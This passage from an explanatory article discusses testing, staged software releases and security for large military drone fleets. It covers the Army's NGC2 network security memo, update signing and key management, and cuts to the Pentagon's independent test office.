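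The last column is also too optimistic, because two designs are never completely independent. Landing programs from different companies may use the same map, and two airframes may have the same radio chip. If a tenth of the 1% risk comes from something both designs share, the chance of losing the whole fleet is about 1 in 900, not 1 in 10,000. Each extra design also needs its own tests, spare parts and training.

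The US Army is moving towards shared software in its command network. DefenseScoop (2026) reported in June that the Army had chosen Lattice to connect data, applications and AI models, under a ten-year contract with Anduril worth up to $20 billion. Shared software makes it much easier for machines from different makers to work together, but a fault in it can affect all of them.

A cheaper option is to vary only the software that matters most in an emergency. Drones could run the same mission software but different backup programs for returning home or landing, each written from scratch by a separate team. Grosvenor and colleagues warn against using a learned model's own confidence as a check, because it has the same blind spots as the model.

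### Releasing a change in stages

Another inexpensive way to add variety is to leave part of the fleet on the old software until the new version is proven. Suppose a supply unit with 1,000 drones wants new software for choosing landing sites.

Engineers first test a new version in simulation. They replay recorded landings, then run whole missions, including some in which only part of the fleet has been updated. The faults they can find depend on the simulator. The Northrop Grumman engineers' simple simulator, which did not run the robots' real code, could have shown that a new rule sent every drone to the same field, but not that a programming error made the landing software crash. Taranta and colleagues also describe a simulator that switches between low and high detail as the computing load changes. This lets engineers simulate more robots, but they could miss a fault that occurs while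 the detail is low.

A few real drones then fly alongside simulated ones. With ten real and 90 simulated, for example, the unit can see how the software handles a full fleet's messages while risking only ten drones. The results will probably look better than those of a fully real flight, because simulated drones, like those at Fort Campbell, don't get in one another's way.

Next, the unit installs the software on a small first group of drones and uses them for ordinary deliveries. If ten drones each make ten flights a day, the group completes 100 flights daily. If the new software fails on one flight in 100, the fault has a 63% chance of appearing on the first day and a 95% chance of appearing by the end of the third. For a fault that occurs once in 1,000 flights, it would take about a month to reach the same 95% chance. The drones should also fly over varied ground, since delivering only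 to farms will not reveal a problem with rooftops.

Somebody has to decide beforehand which results would stop the release. If 2% of landings normally fail, the first group of drones to get the update should expect about six failures in 300 flights. Stopping at 12 failures would halt a harmless update about one time in 50, but it would catch an update that doubles the failure rate only slightly more than half the time. Comparing the group with drones that still have the old version helps, because bad weather or new jamming would affect both.

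If the results are good, the unit might update another 100 drones, then the rest. Installing the software is quick. Taranta and colleagues' team could update 50 robots in 5 to 15 minutes. At that rate, a unit would need between 1 hour 40 minutes and 5 hours to update 1,000 drones in batches of 50. Updating the flight controllers' built-in software (firmware) and calibrating sensors were still slow. If each drone needs ten minutes of calibration by hand, 1,000 drones take 167 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. The main delay in a software change is therefore the days spent watching the first group, but if a change requires calibration, the main delay may be the calibration itself.

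Each drone should keep a copy of its previous software version so that the unit can restore it quickly. Engineers should test restoring the old version as well as installing the new one, because restoration sometimes fails, for instance if the new version has converted the stored maps to a format that the old one can't read. Restoring the old version can also be a bad choice, for example if the unit replaced it because the enemy had learned to jam it.

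Operators need to know about the change before it reaches their drones, and ideally practise with it in simulation. While both versions are in use, giving each operator drones that run only one version helps. Otherwise, when several drones need help, the operator has to remember which fly to a recovery point and which land where they are.

### The Army's network memo

Testing for accidental faults won't show whether an attacker could take over the system. In September 2025, US Army experts found serious security gaps in a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a network that connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril was building it with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller companies, and said it had a prototype working in a field test eight weeks after winning the contract.

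Reuters' *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system ‘very high risk’* (2025) describes the memo, written by Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology officer and the prototype's authorising official. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system kept no log of what they did. It also ran outside companies' applications that the Army had not assessed. One had 25 serious vulnerabilities, and three others each had more than 200 that still needed assessment. Chiulli wrote that an opponent could probably gain lasting, undetected access. According to Pomerleau, in *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, Chiulli also complained of "a rush to get capabilities into the system" without proper oversight.

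Anduril called the memo an outdated snapshot and said it had already dealt with the concerns. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. The Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, said the memo was part of a process that had helped the Army prioritise and reduce the risks. But The Washington Times (2025) reported in December that lawmakers were considering withholding half of the programme's development money until they had proof that it worked.

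By August 2026 the checks were much stronger. Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) reports that NGC2 combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors, and that each application had to pass code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before entering the system. Security teams kept scanning the software while soldiers used it. In one test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in an application and automatically isolated it while people investigated.

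Most of this evidence comes from the Army and its suppliers, who have an interest in showing that they fixed the problems, although Army Cyber Command also did its own assessments. Some soldiers still temporarily lost access to parts of the network, and others kept whiteboard maps as a backup while they learned to use their tablets.

Automatic isolation can itself cause a common-mode failure. If the monitoring software wrongly isolates an application that every drone operator uses, they all lose it at once. Units therefore need a way to work without that application, even if it is only a whiteboard.

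### Access, signatures and captured machines

The memo's complaints about access concern a basic security rule that each person and program should have only the permissions they need. An operator of supply drones should be able to send orders to those drones, but not to another unit's drones, and should not be able to change the software. Releasing an update could require two people, so that one stolen password is not enough. Security rules can also make a system harder to use. According to Axios, an earlier version of the tablet software made troops repeatedly enter long passwords while wearing combat gloves in moving vehicles. Commanders got the vendors to replace this with a single login, with further checks in the background.

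Drones also need a way to recognise genuine updates. The force can attach a digital signature, a code that it computes from the update with a secret key. Each drone has a matching public key that can check the signature but can't create one. If anyone alters the signed update, the check fails and the drone rejects it. But a valid signature shows only that someone signed the update with the secret key and that nobody has changed it since. A faulty update with a valid signature would install on all 1,000 drones, and so would a malicious one if somebody stole the secret key.

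An old update still has a valid signature, so an attacker could resend one that contains a known weakness. The usual defence is for drones to reject any version older than the one they have, but this also stops operators from returning to an earlier version after a bad release. One solution is for drones to accept an older version only with a separate signed permission that expires after a few hours.

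A force also has to assume that the enemy will capture some of its drones. Skilled engineers with enough time may be able to extract any keys and data stored on them. If all 1,000 drones share one key, a single capture could expose the whole fleet's messages. If each drone has its own key, the force can tell the rest to reject the lost drone's key. Drones out of contact won't receive that instruction, so keys should also expire unless the force renews them, as mission permissions do. Storing only the current mission's routes and contacts further limits what the enemy can learn.

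### What speed costs and what testing costs

The model of the adaptation cycle can roughly estimate when testing is worth the delay. In the earlier example, the enemy took eight weeks to counter a method and the force took four to replace it, so the force had a working method 67% of the time. Adding a week of tests reduces this to 62% (8 ÷ 13). The extra week breaks even if one untested release in 13 would be useless, and it is worthwhile if the tests would fix more releases than that. This counts only lost working time, so the case for testing is stronger if a bad release would also destroy drones or injure people.

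In the U.S. Army's *Army leaders*, one official says of NGC2 that the biggest risk to national security is "not moving fast enough". Anduril argues, in a statement that Chomsky reports, that an 85% solution today is far better than a perfect one that arrives too late. Whether that is true depends on what the 85% means. If 15 of every 100 drones fail, a commander can make up for it by sending more, but that won't help if the whole fleet fails on 15 missions in 100.

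Outsiders have difficulty judging how well a given machine performs. Reuters' *U.S. defence firm Anduril faces setbacks from drone crashes* reported that two of Anduril's Altius drones crashed during US Air Force tests in November 2025, one after nosediving 8,000 feet. The company called such incidents isolated examples among hundreds of tests and said Altius had flown more than 2,000 hours, but it gave no results for those hours. Reuters could not determine how many test flights had failed, so the two crashes could be a sign of a serious problem or of a healthy test programme.

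### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Pentagon's independent Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) exists to provide such figures. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to it. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*, Hegseth said the office did redundant work and slowed the delivery of weapons to troops, while former officials warned that the cuts could remove critical independent oversight.

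*Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), by the congressional watchdog GAO, shows that the office went from 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025 to 30 in June, and had 45 by January 2026. The team that assesses cyber security was back to nine of its original ten posts, but the land warfare team had only five of 19. The office oversaw 265 programmes in 2024 and 173 in 2025.

The reorganisation streamlined some processes, according to GAO, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The gap in oversight is particularly wide for weapons on the Pentagon's faster purchasing route. As of February 2026, the office's list included only 15 of about 110 programmes on that route (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). Those programmes skip some of the usual steps, so independent tests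 are especially useful for them.

The results also became harder to find. Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) reported in August that the office had taken its annual reports off its public website, despite a legal duty to publish them online. A Pentagon official said foreign adversaries could use AI tools to infer American weaknesses from the reports. The concern has some merit, since one published fault could help an enemy against thousands of identical drones. But the office could withhold the details of a fault and still publish whether a weapon passed. According to POGO, a watchdog group, the office had removed only the links, and the files were still on the site on 17 August. If so, the change hindered ordinary readers much more than a determined intelligence service.

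Congress may reverse some of this. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), a bill dated 8 December, has sections on the test office's deputy directors, the availability of its annual reports, and test corridors for small drones. It was not yet law on that date.

### Which checks software can do

More testing does not have to cause delays. GAO argues that software-driven weapons need repeated testing throughout development, rather than a slow sequence with testing near the end. It has also recommended involving testers when a programme first plans its purchases, and planning early for digital twins, which are virtual copies of real machines. The Pentagon agreed, but as of March 2026 GAO still listed the recommendation as open.

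Software can do much of the repetitive work:

| Question | What software can do | What still needs people or real machines |
|---|---|---|
| Have old faults come back? | Replay recorded missions after every change | Deciding whether a new behaviour is a fault |
| Can old and new versions work together? | Simulate fleets with both | Trying them over poor radio links |
| Does the code contain known weaknesses? | Scan every update | Finding design mistakes, such as giving every user access to everything |
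| Does it work against an opponent? | Simulate known kinds of jamming | Trials against people who are trying to defeat it |
| Do operators understand the change? | Record errors and delays in a simulator | Finding out what operators expected to happen |

Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, whose division is testing NGC2, told Axios that building the whole system and only then taking it apart for security scans would take forever. Scanning each piece as it arrives avoids that delay. Independent testers are still needed, because engineers who misunderstood a problem when they wrote the software may repeat the misunderstanding in their automated tests.

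A sensible compromise is to test a change more when a mistake could stop more machines or would be harder for the unit to undo. In a fleet of 1,000 drones, ten supply drones can try a new landing rule after a few hours of simulation, because the other 990 can keep working if it fails. Testing in combat is harder to justify for armed drones, because restoring the previous version won't help anyone a faulty one has already hurt. The data layer that connects every unit and the backup program that takes over when a drone's other software fails should also have longer and more independent tests, because the force may have no working drones if either fails everywhere at once.
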